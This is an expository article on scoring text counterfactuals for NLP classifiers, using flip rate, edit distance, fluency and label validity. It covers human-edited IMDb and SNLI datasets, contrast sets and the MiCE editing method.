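# Evaluating text counterfactuals: label flip, minimality, fluency and change of the correct label

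## What a text counterfactual is and how it is scored

A text counterfactual is a version of a text edited so that a given program, or a careful reader, would label it differently from the original. The program is usually a text classifier, which sorts texts into a fixed set of labels. For example, it might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news articles by topic, or pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second. Large language models can do the same job when prompted for a label. The classifier or language model under study is called the explained model. To find out why it labeled a review negative, someone can change a few words and run it again. If swapping "dull" for "sharp" changes the label to positive, the original label depended on that word, at least in that sentence.

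Researchers make such edits for two purposes, and Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) test the same edits for both in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. One is to explain or probe a model, as in the example above. The other is counterfactual data augmentation, adding edited texts with their new correct labels to a model's training data. Researchers hope that a model trained on both "the plot is dull" and "the plot is sharp" will learn which words matter. Much of the confusion over scoring comes from a difference between the two purposes that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Truth or Twist?*. An edit that explains a model has to change the model's prediction, whereas an edit for training data has to change the correct label, the one a careful human reader would give.

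### The closest text with another label

Write f for the explained model, x for the original text and d for some measure of distance between texts. The counterfactual x′ is then the solution of a search problem:

x′ = the text z with the smallest d(x, z) such that f(z) ≠ f(x)

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. A common variant fixes a target label y′ in advance and requires f(x′) = y′. The two forms are equivalent when there are only two labels, but not when there are four news topics, because the model may classify a text edited towards "sports" as "business".

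Requiring closeness needs more justification than requiring a changed answer, because a distant text can cross the model's decision boundary just as well. *ExSum* (2022) justifies closeness on the grounds that people have to understand how the new text relates to the old one. An unrelated rave review also gets a positive label, but it doesn't show people why the original didn't.

Nobody can search all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or word pieces), a nine-token sentence has about 270,000 one-token replacements, which a computer can try. It has about 32 billion two-token replacements, which would take roughly a year to try at a thousand texts a second, and about 2.3 quadrillion three-token replacements. A 200-token review has about 18 trillion two-token replacements. Insertions and deletions add even more candidates.

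A better search algorithm does not avoid this difficulty in general. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) studied whether changing at most k features of an input can change a classifier's output. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, a fast algorithm can answer this by changing features one at a time, starting with those that move the sum most towards the other side, and counting the changes. In a neural network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and the problem becomes NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

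Even finding an approximately optimal edit is hard in the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) score an edit by adding its size to a penalty for missing the desired output. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^(p(n)) of the best one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and binary inputs. They also describe an earlier result that matters for edits meant to be both small and natural. Finding the smallest change is easy for a simple perceptron, but becomes NP-complete when a neural network must also classify the result as plausible.

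These statements concern worst cases, and typical sentences may be easier. Artelt and colleagues themselves suggest giving up on the "best" counterfactual and aiming for one with reasonable properties. Existing methods mostly do this already, returning an edit that works and looks small without proving that no smaller one exists. Kalyvas and colleagues call an edit minimal if it preserves much of the original, and they explicitly make no claim about all possible texts.

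### One sentence, four edits

An invented example shows how the measures behave. The original text, "the plot is dull and the acting is flat", has nine tokens, and both the model being explained and careful readers label it negative. There are four candidate edits, and the outcomes in the last two columns are assumed.

| Edit | New text | Token edits | Divided by longer length | Model flips | Correct label changes |
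|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the plot is sharp and the acting is superb | 2 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| B | the storyline is dull and the acting is flat | 1 | 0.11 | yes | no |
| C | what a wonderful film | 9 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| D | the plot is not dull and the acting is not flat | 2 | 0.18 | no | yes |

The explained model changes its answer on A, B and C, a rate of 3/4. The correct label changes on A, C and D, also a rate of 3/4. The two rates are equal even though only half of the edits, A and C, change both. Of the three edits that change the model's answer, B is the closest to the original text, so the definition selects it even though it does not change the correct label.

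### Counting flips

The standard measure is the flip rate, the share of edits on which the explained model's answer changes:

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Here N is the number of edited texts, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Papers use different names for this quantity. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) call it the flip rate in *CEval*, a benchmark for methods that generate counterfactuals. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) call it the label flip score in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. Kalyvas and colleagues call it faithfulness, because in their experiments the model being explained writes the edits itself.

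Small changes to the formula can matter a good deal. One version replaces f(xᵢ), the explained model's first answer, with the correct label of the original, and replaces f(xᵢ′) with the answer of a judge model, which stands in for human readers. Wang and colleagues use this version in *Truth or Twist?* because they are interested in correct labels. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time, this version gives a flip rate of 10 percent even when every text is left unedited, since the judge's mistakes on the originals count as flips. The choice of N matters as well. Some methods return nothing when their search fails, and others filter out bad results before scoring, so a rate over the surviving edits can look much better than a rate over all the input texts.

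A flip is all or nothing, while most classifiers put a probability on each label. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the average change in the probability of the target label:

ΔP = (1/N) · Σ [ P(yᵢ′ ∣ xᵢ′) − P(yᵢ′ ∣ xᵢ) ]

Their reason is that some edits nearly flip the model's label. Say the model gives the original sentence a 0.10 probability of being positive, and gives edits A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.99 and 0.45. The changes are 0.85, 0.45, 0.89 and 0.35, which average 0.635. Edit D does not count toward the flip rate, although it moved the model most of the way to the 0.5 threshold, and edit B only just crossed it.

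Some methods reject such narrow flips. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) replaces the most influential words of a text one at a time and accepts a result only if the target label's probability exceeds 1/k plus a margin, where k is the number of labels. With two labels and the margin of 0.15 that Bhan and colleagues found reasonable for film reviews, the threshold is 0.65, which B would not meet. A margin makes a flip less fragile, but it doesn't affect whether a reader would agree with the new label.

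### Measuring the size of an edit

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Edit C shows how the count works when nothing survives: four substitutions and five deletions make nine. A raw count favours short texts, because nine edits rewrite a sentence completely and barely touch a long review. Many researchers therefore divide by the length of the longer text:

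normalised distance = lev(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Kalyvas and colleagues report one minus this number and call it closeness, so higher is better in their results.

Evaluators should also state whether they measure distance in characters or tokens. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it by single-character edits in one place and describe it as a token-level measure in another. In the worked example, the unit would affect whether B or D is closer to the original. B is closer in tokens, with a distance of 1 against 2 for D. Both have a distance of eight characters, but after division by length D is slightly closer, at 0.17 against 0.18.

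Edit distance is blind to meaning: replacing "dull" with "boring" costs as much as replacing it with "sharp". Semantic similarity is supposed to fill that gap. An encoder model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector e(x), and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

For toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Bhan and colleagues use a general-purpose encoder for scoring because vectors taken from inside a sentiment classifier would make any two texts with the same sentiment look alike, whatever they were about.

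An edit that changes the correct label has to change the meaning, at least in the respect that the label describes, so a perfect similarity score of 1 is the wrong target. A synonym swap such as B will tend to score higher than a real reversal such as A. High similarity is best taken as a sign that the edit left the rest of the text unchanged.

Neither kind of measure is very informative without the flip rate, as results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues show. They used several methods to edit IMDb film reviews, then checked whether the edits flipped the label given by the model being explained, a small sentiment classifier.

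| Method | Flip rate (explained model), % | Semantic similarity | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE, a word-swapping attack | 79.6 | 0.99 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4, editing only words it had first picked out | 97.2 | 0.89 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly for minimal changes | 100.0 | 0.63 | 0.642 |
| Polyjuice, a fine-tuned text generator | 96.9 | 0.25 | 0.884 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest flip rate, but it rewrites well over half of each review. Polyjuice's outputs look a lot like edit C. BAE, which is designed to fool a classifier, makes the smallest edits, and the table doesn't measure whether a reader would see any change of sentiment in them.

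### Measuring fluency

An edit can be small and still leave a text that nobody would write. The usual automatic check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The language model reads the tokens t₁ to tₙ in order and gives each one a probability p based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ ∣ t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. Replacing the last token with an odd word of probability 0.01 lowers the product to 1/1,600 and more than doubles the perplexity, to 6.32. In a text of a hundred tokens, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by about 3 percent.

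Most papers compute perplexity using probabilities from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, though Nguyen and colleagues note that any other strong text generator would work. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) reports the median perplexity over all edits, so that a few garbled edits don't distort the result. Text with lower perplexity usually counts as more fluent, though readers do not always find it so.

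Perplexity also depends on the original. A clumsy review stays clumsy after a good edit, and it would be unfair to blame the editor. Hence the perplexity ratio:

perplexity ratio = perplexity(x′) / perplexity(x)

A ratio of 1 means the edit did not change how predictable the text is. In the four-token example, the ratio is 6.32/2.83, or 2.24.

Bhan and colleagues report this ratio for 1,000 short IMDb reviews. CLOSS, which searches in the classifier's own vector space, changed 2.3 percent of the words at a ratio of 1.47. TIGTEC changed 4.2 percent at 1.25. Polyjuice, which writes freely without consulting the classifier, had the most natural text by this measure, with a ratio of 1.09 for the closest of its three attempts, but that text differed from the original in 72.2 percent of its words and flipped the classifier's prediction only 60.8 percent of the time. Among these three methods, larger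 edits were more fluent. MiCE, which blanks out stretches of text and has a language model refill them, changed 18 percent of the words at a ratio of 1.35, which is worse than TIGTEC on both measures. Some methods are therefore better than others overall, and there is room to improve on one measure without worsening the other.

A similar measure is the ratio of the language model's losses. For a model that reads left to right, the loss is the average of −log p, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Both ratios are 1 when the losses are equal, and they usually differ otherwise. In the four-token example, the perplexity ratio is 2.24 and the loss ratio is 1.77. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2022) uses the loss ratio during the search and discards any candidate above 1.5.

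Human raters also judged plausibility, which is broader than fluency and covers whether a text could really occur in its domain. They scored 50 short film reviews and their 50 edited versions from 1 (not a movie review) to 5 (a movie review). The edited texts averaged 3.33, and the originals, all genuine reviews, averaged 3.66. Most of the edited texts' shortfall from 5 was therefore present before editing, so the 3.33 alone would make the edits look worse than they were.

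### Four possible outcomes

Distance and fluency describe the edited text, but what we can learn about the model from an edit depends on whether the model's answer changed and whether the correct label changed. We assume for now that there are two labels and that the model labeled the original text correctly.

| | Correct label changes | Correct label stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flips** | The model followed a real change of meaning (A, C). | The model reacted to something that should not matter (B). |
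| **Model does not flip** | The model missed a change that readers see (D). | The edit failed, or the model rightly ignored it ("the acting is very flat"). |

Edit B is an adversarial example, an edited input that changes the model's answer although the correct label stays the same. It still helps explain this model, because it shows that the negative label depended on the word "plot", which is a defect. B may be the most useful of the four edits for someone debugging the model, but it is a distraction for someone who wants to know why a sensible model would label the review negative. Researchers disagree about whether such an edit counts as a counterfactual. Nguyen and colleagues include adversarial attacks in their definition, while Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, hold that a counterfactual should ideally change people's answer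 as well.

The two assumptions behind the grid often fail. If the model was wrong about the original text and the edit flips its prediction but not the correct label, the flip corrects a mistake. With three or more labels, the model's answer and the correct label can both change and still disagree. Some edited texts also have no clear correct label. For example, readers could reasonably disagree about whether "The plot is sharp and the acting is flat" is positive or negative.

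*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formally describes the two mismatched outcomes for images. It distinguishes inputs on which a model is too sensitive, like B, from inputs on which it is too invariant, like D. The usual definition of the first kind requires only that the change be small, and assumes without checking that small changes don't affect the correct label. This assumption is unsafe for text, where adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

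A better distance measure would not let minimality replace a check of the correct label. It would have to place every text with the same correct label as the original nearer to it than any text with a different one. Token edit distance does not do this. "The story drags and the cast seems bored" has the same correct label as the original sentence and is six edits away, while D has the opposite label and is two edits away. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance with the required property is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label every new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

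Training a model to ignore small changes can make it worse at detecting those that change the correct label. One classifier of handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the right digit on 87 percent of test images under any change up to a set size. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images within that size, aiming to make people see a different digit. The classifier often kept its original answer when it should have changed it. Its labels matched people's on 60 percent of the images altered by a program and 12 percent of those the researchers altered by hand.

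### Two meanings of "validity"

Papers call a successful edit "valid", but they use the word in two senses. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* counts an edit as valid if it changes the classifier's output, while *Truth or Twist?* requires a change in the ground-truth label. Recent work such as *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) still treats the label flip rate as the primary measure of validity, but readers can interpret that rate only if they know which of the two labels it tracks.

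The survey of 66 studies by Wang, Qiu and colleagues uses both meanings. Its definition of a counterfactual requires the explained model to give the target label, but its formula for validity instead uses labels from human annotators, a fine-tuned classifier or a vote among several models. Of the nine methods it lists that prompt a language model, two had people judge validity, three used models, and four have no entry for it. A validity of 0.75 could therefore mean that A, B and C from the worked example were counted as valid, or that A, C and D were.

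Which of these an investigator wants depends on the purpose. Someone explaining a model needs that model's own flips rather than a judge's opinion, because the judge may have a different decision boundary. Someone augmenting training data needs the correct label. If they add B as a positive example because the model's prediction flipped, they train the model to treat a dull storyline as praise. D scores zero as an explanation, but with the right label it may be the best training example of the four, since the model currently gets it wrong. C is harmless as training data but nearly worthless as an explanation.

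Testing a model is closer to the second purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked language models to make test items harder without changing the correct label, then measured consistency, which is how often the classifier labels both the original and the edited text correctly. On sentence pairs edited by GPT-3.5, a classifier's accuracy fell from 86.25 to 57.42 percent. The drop may show that the classifier is brittle. But nobody checked that the correct labels were unchanged after editing, so some of the drop may equally come from edits like D, where the classifier would have been right to change its answer.

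## Reviews and sentence pairs edited by people to change the correct label

Someone has to read an edited text to know whether the edit changed the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) also had people write the edits. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rewrite film reviews and pairs of sentences so that a different label became correct. The finished datasets contain edits by 518 workers, and wages totaled $10,778.

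### What the workers did

For the reviews, Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb training set and drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review and were told to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. The researchers then read every revision and rejected about 2 percent because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one revision, chosen at random if there were two, and split the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

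Many workers swapped adjectives, but some edits were subtler. One worker changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to is "supposed to be fantastic". Another put sarcastic quotation marks around "thriller-drama", and another raised the reviewer's rating from 3 stars to 8.

The sentence pairs come from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier predicts how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. One premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise." The original hypothesis, that the man has no glasses, contradicts it. One revised hypothesis, "The man wears glasses", is an entailment. Another, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral because the glasses could be another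 kind.

Each pair therefore has two possible new labels, and workers could reach each by editing either the premise or the hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues collected all four revisions. Three other workers checked every new label, and the researchers settled their disagreements. A pair stayed in the dataset only if all four revisions passed, which removed about 9 percent of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which reuses the dataset, lists 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revised ones.

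Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, later measured how much of each text the workers had changed by dividing the edit distance in tokens by the length of the original. The average was 0.14 for reviews, 0.17 for premises and 0.19 for hypotheses. For a 200-token review, 0.14 means 28 token edits, which is a small part of the text but much more than a one-word change.

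### When the correct label moves and the classifier does not

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original reviews, the revised ones or both, then tested each classifier on both kinds. Three appear below: a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up weighted word counts; a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads the text in both directions; and BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

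| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals, % | Accuracy on revisions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | originals | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| SVM | revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| SVM | both | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | originals | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | revisions | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | both | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | originals | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT | revisions | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| BERT | both | 88.5 | 95.1 |

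A review and its revision have opposite correct labels, so a classifier that gives both the same answer gets exactly one of them right. The SVM's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 51.0 percent, so it must have given the same answer to both texts in between 29 and 69 percent of the pairs. For BERT the range is about 5 to 30 percent. In these pairs the correct label changed but the model's answer did not, as with edit D in the worked example.

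The losses in the other direction show that the revised reviews are no freer of spurious associations than the originals. The SVM trained on the originals learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change these words, so negative horror reviews became positive horror reviews, and the association reversed in the revised set. When a model trains on both sets, the opposite associations cancel out.

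BERT had more difficulty with the sentence pairs. After training on about 1,700 original pairs, it scored 72.2 percent on originals, 59.5 percent on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 39.7 percent on pairs with a revised premise. When trained on revised premises instead, it scored 66.3 percent on revised premises but only 50.6 percent on originals. Training on revised hypotheses barely changed its score on originals, which was 71.9 percent. Even after training on 500,000 original pairs, BERT scored only 54.3 percent on revised premises, compared with 90.4 percent on originals.

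One experiment shows where some of this failure comes from. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses classified 69.0 percent of the original pairs correctly, about twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. When workers revise the premise to fit each of the other two labels, the hypothesis stays the same, so the classifier's answer does too. An answer that was right for the original pair is therefore wrong for both revisions, while one that was wrong is right for exactly one of them. This gives an expected accuracy on revised premises of (100 − 69)/2, or 15.5 percent, close to the measured 15.4 percent.

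The older accuracies are not good estimates for current language models. Even in the same experiments, BERT reached 88.3 percent on revised reviews after training on 19,000 originals, and in 2024 a classifier that Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues trained only on originals reached 91.7 percent. The test is still good because a model can pass it only by changing its answer when readers would.

### Contrast sets written without a model

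A drop in accuracy might also mean that the edited texts are harder to read or badly labelled. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, checked this with edits written by experts. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item that stay close to the original and usually have a different correct label. Experts judged what counted as close, without a formula. They also wrote the edits without consulting a model, because writers who see a model's answers tend to target that model's weaknesses.

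"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. For IMDb, three expert annotators re-edited the 488 test reviews that the crowd workers had revised, along with 100 validation reviews, which took about 70 hours. A BERT classifier scored 93.8 percent on the originals and 84.2 percent on the experts' edits. It got both versions right in 77.8 percent of pairs, leaving 22.2 percent with at least one error. The error rates on the two versions, 6.2 and 15.8 percent, add up to almost exactly that figure, so the classifier hardly ever got both versions wrong, and in nearly every failed pair it gave both the same label.

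Unlike the models, people did almost as well on the edits as on the originals. Members of the team who had not written the edits labelled at least 100 originals and their edited versions, scoring 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edits. On two reading-comprehension datasets, people scored 3.0 and 6.8 points lower on the edits, while the models scored about 15 points lower on each.

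A high score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a low one, because experts write only a few of the possible small edits to each text, and a model that handles those may still fail on others.

### Human edits as a yardstick

These datasets became the standard of comparison for editing programs because people checked the labels, no classifier influenced the edits, and the workers' instructions covered the new label, the size of the edit and the quality of the text, which the automatic measures also assess. Human edits also provide a reference point for distance scores. In the comparison by Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, the experts' review edits had an average distance of 0.16. GPT-3.5 matched that, GPT-4 averaged 0.29, and Llama 2 70B averaged 1.37, which means that, on average, it made more token edits than there were tokens in the original.

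But each published edit is only one of several possible edits. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap between two workers' edits to the same review by dividing the number of positions both had changed by the number at least one had changed. The overlap averaged 25.5 percent, ranging from 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2 percent for those of more than 300. A program that edits different words from the published revision is not necessarily worse, since a second worker would probably have edited different words too.

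Nobody has shown that the human edits are the smallest possible. The experts changed more than the crowd workers did on the same 488 reviews, so for some reviews a crowd worker made a smaller edit than the expert did. In one review, an expert changed a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one, although a positive review could also call a premise promising. Some human edits are also unnatural. One crowd worker, asked to make a hypothesis contradict a premise about a man by a glass door, wrote "A glass man by a door."

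The most serious limit of the human edits is that they give no direct evidence of why a particular classifier made its prediction. The editors never saw a model, so their edits show what would change a reader's label. A BERT classifier's prediction does change on most of the edited texts, but if 28 tokens have changed, the flip does not show which of them affected the prediction. A two-word edit that flips the same classifier's prediction explains it better, even if it barely resembles the human edit.

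Recent language models may also copy the human edits, which have been public for years. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced an edit identical to a human one.

### Training on edited texts

Kaushik and colleagues hoped that classifiers trained on both versions of a text would also do better on new kinds of text, and sentiment classifiers did. BERT scored 85.1 percent on Amazon product reviews after training on originals and revisions, compared with 80.0 percent after training on the same number of texts, all originals.

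The benefit of training on edited examples disappeared for sentence pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared classifiers trained on the 8,300 original and revised pairs with classifiers trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Those trained on the edited set did no better on inference pairs from other sources, and did worse when every hypothesis ended with "and false is not true", a phrase that does not change the correct label. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

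Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how correctly labelled edits can do harm. Suppose a worker turns an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children in the sentence stays the same while the label changes, so a classifier may learn that numbers don't matter and then fail when someone changes "two" to "three". In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that training on such partial edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the genuine signal. This is consistent with their experiments, in which a classifier trained only on edits that insert words scored 55.0 percent on edits involving negation, against 69.3 percent for one trained on ordinary pairs.

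Machine-written edits add label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. Some methods assume that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, point out that this assumption mislabels edits such as "supposed to be great". They trained a second classifier to predict the new label from the original text, its label and the edited text. When people labelled only 10 percent of the edits, the gains were comparable to those from labelling all of them.

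The opposite assumption, that every edit changes the label, can be just as harmful. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) deliberately made this assumption in *People Make Better Edits* to see how far full automation could go in detecting sexism and hate speech. In a sentence about whom the writer dislikes, the text generator Polyjuice changed "female engineering teachers" to "female managers teachers". The sentence was still as sexist as before, but it was labelled non-sexist. Polyjuice's developers reported that 40 to 63 percent of its edits leave the label unchanged, depending on the task. Edits made up half of the hate-speech training data, so at those rates 20 to 32 percent of all training labels would be wrong. Training on human edits worked best for hate speech, with ChatGPT's edits close behind, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism.

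Two comparisons directly test whether machine edits can replace human ones. The more recent is in *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), where a language model revises an edit until the model being explained gives the target label. The table shows accuracy on human-edited test texts, with the best machine editor's result for each comparison.

| Test texts | Comparison | No edits in training, % | Human edits, % | Best machine edits, % |
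|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues | 91.7 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | Wang and colleagues | 50.1 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| SNLI, revised premise | Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues | 43.6 | 63.4 | 54.6 |
| SNLI, revised premise | Wang and colleagues | 33.4 | 50.9 | 35.4 |
| SNLI, revised hypothesis | Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues | 59.8 | 70.5 | 54.5 |
| SNLI, revised hypothesis | Wang and colleagues | 33.9 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
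| Hate speech | Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues | 83.3 | 94.3 | 86.0 |

Machine edits are now a reasonable substitute for human edits of film reviews, but not of inference pairs, at least when they come from the models in these comparisons. The same pool of people wrote the training and test edits, which gives human edits some advantage in the test, but that can't explain why machine edits also lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs in the 2024 comparison. The 2026 inference results are weaker evidence, since the classifier trained without edits got only 40.9 percent of ordinary pairs right. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports a similar split, in which machine edits generally helped topic classifiers on human-edited texts but hurt performance on English inference pairs.

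Stronger models may narrow the gap. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* that GPT-3.5's edits helped small classifiers most on tasks that GPT-3.5 did well. The edits raised the classifiers' scores by about 11 points on sentiment, where GPT-3.5 reached about 93 percent accuracy, but lowered them by 4 points on a relation-extraction dataset where GPT-3.5 scored only 22. Wang and colleagues' training edits came from OLMo2-7B, a small open model, so their results probably understate what the best current models could do.

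Filtering the edits may also help. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the task is to judge the opinion expressed about one aspect of a product or service. Accuracy on edited test pairs was 62.8 percent without edited training data, 68.7 percent with edits from a plain prompt and 74.6 percent with edits that passed validation. The last two sets of edits were also written differently, so validation may account for only part of the gain.

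## MiCE: edits searched for until the model changes its answer

MiCE keeps editing a text until one particular classifier changes its answer, and nobody checks whether the correct label has changed too. The people who edited reviews and sentence pairs by hand, by contrast, never saw a classifier's answers. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) starts from the idea that people usually explain an event by saying why it happened rather than something else. Suppose someone asks where to find a clean pillowcase that is not in use, and the answer is the drawer. The bed is wrong because the pillowcase there is in use, and the laundry hamper is wrong because the pillowcases there are dirty. A different part of the question rules out each alternative, and editing only that part makes the alternative correct. Deleting "not" makes the bed the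 right answer, and replacing "clean" with "dirty" makes it the hamper.

A MiCE edit therefore always aims at a particular target label, and it succeeds when the explained model gives that label.

### How the search works

The editor is T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. Ross and colleagues first train it further on texts with some tokens blanked out and a label in front, so that it learns to fill the gaps to suit the label. To edit a new text, the program blanks out the tokens to which the explained model's answer is most sensitive, puts the target label in front and has T5 fill the gaps.

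In each round, the program blanks out four shares of the tokens, up to 55 percent of the text, and fills the gaps in 15 ways for each share. It stops when the explained model gives the target label. Otherwise it edits the three most promising candidates again, for at most three rounds in total. This allows up to 60 candidates in the first round and 180 in each of the other two, or 420 in all. Editing an IMDb review of about 230 tokens takes 15 seconds on average. If several edits succeed, Ross and colleagues score the smallest.

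### Three scores and what they came to

The flip rate is the share of texts for which the search finds an edit that gets the target label from the explained model. Minimality is the edit distance in words, divided by the length of the original:

minimality = lev(x, x′) / |x|

Lower scores are better. Edit D from the worked example, which inserts two words into a nine-word sentence, scores 0.22 here instead of 0.18 because the divisor is the length of the original sentence (nine words) rather than that of the longer, edited one (eleven).

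For fluency, Ross and colleagues make one copy of the text for each of its N tokens, hide a different token in each copy, and measure how badly T5 predicts the hidden token from the words on both sides:

loss(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ ∣ all other tokens of x)

fluency = loss(x′) / loss(x)

The aim is a ratio of 1.0.

The MiCE paper tested the method on 5,000 IMDb reviews; 7,307 online discussion-group posts, which a classifier sorts into six broad topics (Newsgroups); and 4,934 multiple-choice questions about short passages (RACE). The models being explained were versions of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, each trained for one task.

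| Dataset | Explained model's accuracy, % | Flip rate (explained model), % | Minimality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 95.9 | 100.0 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 85.3 | 99.2 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 84.0 | 91.5 | 0.331 | 0.981 |

These results are from 2021, and getting such an edit has become much simpler since. Kalyvas and colleagues prompt a language model for one.

The flip rate is a poor way to tell good versions of MiCE from bad ones. When Ross and colleagues skipped the extra training of the editor, the flip rate on IMDb was still 99.5 percent, but the average edit was twice as large, at 0.360. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the search ends when the explained model's prediction changes, which ties the edits to that model. This stopping rule also means that a long enough search will produce a flip for almost any review,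 so the method's quality shows in how much of the review it rewrites.

The fluency scores need some caution because they come from T5, which also generates the edits. All three ratios are slightly below 1, so the edited texts were a little easier for T5 to predict than the originals. On IMDb, a weaker version of MiCE that rewrote 30.2 percent of the words had an even lower ratio, 0.952. One would expect this if T5 simply assigns high probabilities to text like its own output.

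A ratio near 1 also does not mean that the text makes sense. One Newsgroups post is about the history of Shea Stadium in New York. MiCE replaced the team names to change the predicted topic from recreation to "alt", which in this dataset contains only posts about atheism. The edited post says that the "New York Football Atheists" had moved to MetLife Stadium.

### Comparison with human edits

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on the IMDb contrast set, in which experts had edited reviews to change the correct label. They kept the 76 reviews for which the expert's edit also changed the explained model's prediction. MiCE changed the prediction on all 76. Its edits were about a fifth larger than the experts', with an average minimality of 0.179 against 0.149. Its fluency ratio was 0.949, further from the target of 1.0 than the experts' 1.01.

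MiCE and the expert also tended to change different words. On average, MiCE changed 29.8 percent of the tokens that the expert had changed. The crowd workers who edited the same review overlapped by 25.5 percent on a stricter measure. For two edits of equal size, that corresponds to about 41 percent on the measure used for MiCE, so MiCE and an expert seem to agree less than two people do. Ross and colleagues don't regard this as a failing, because MiCE's edits, unlike the experts', explain a classifier.

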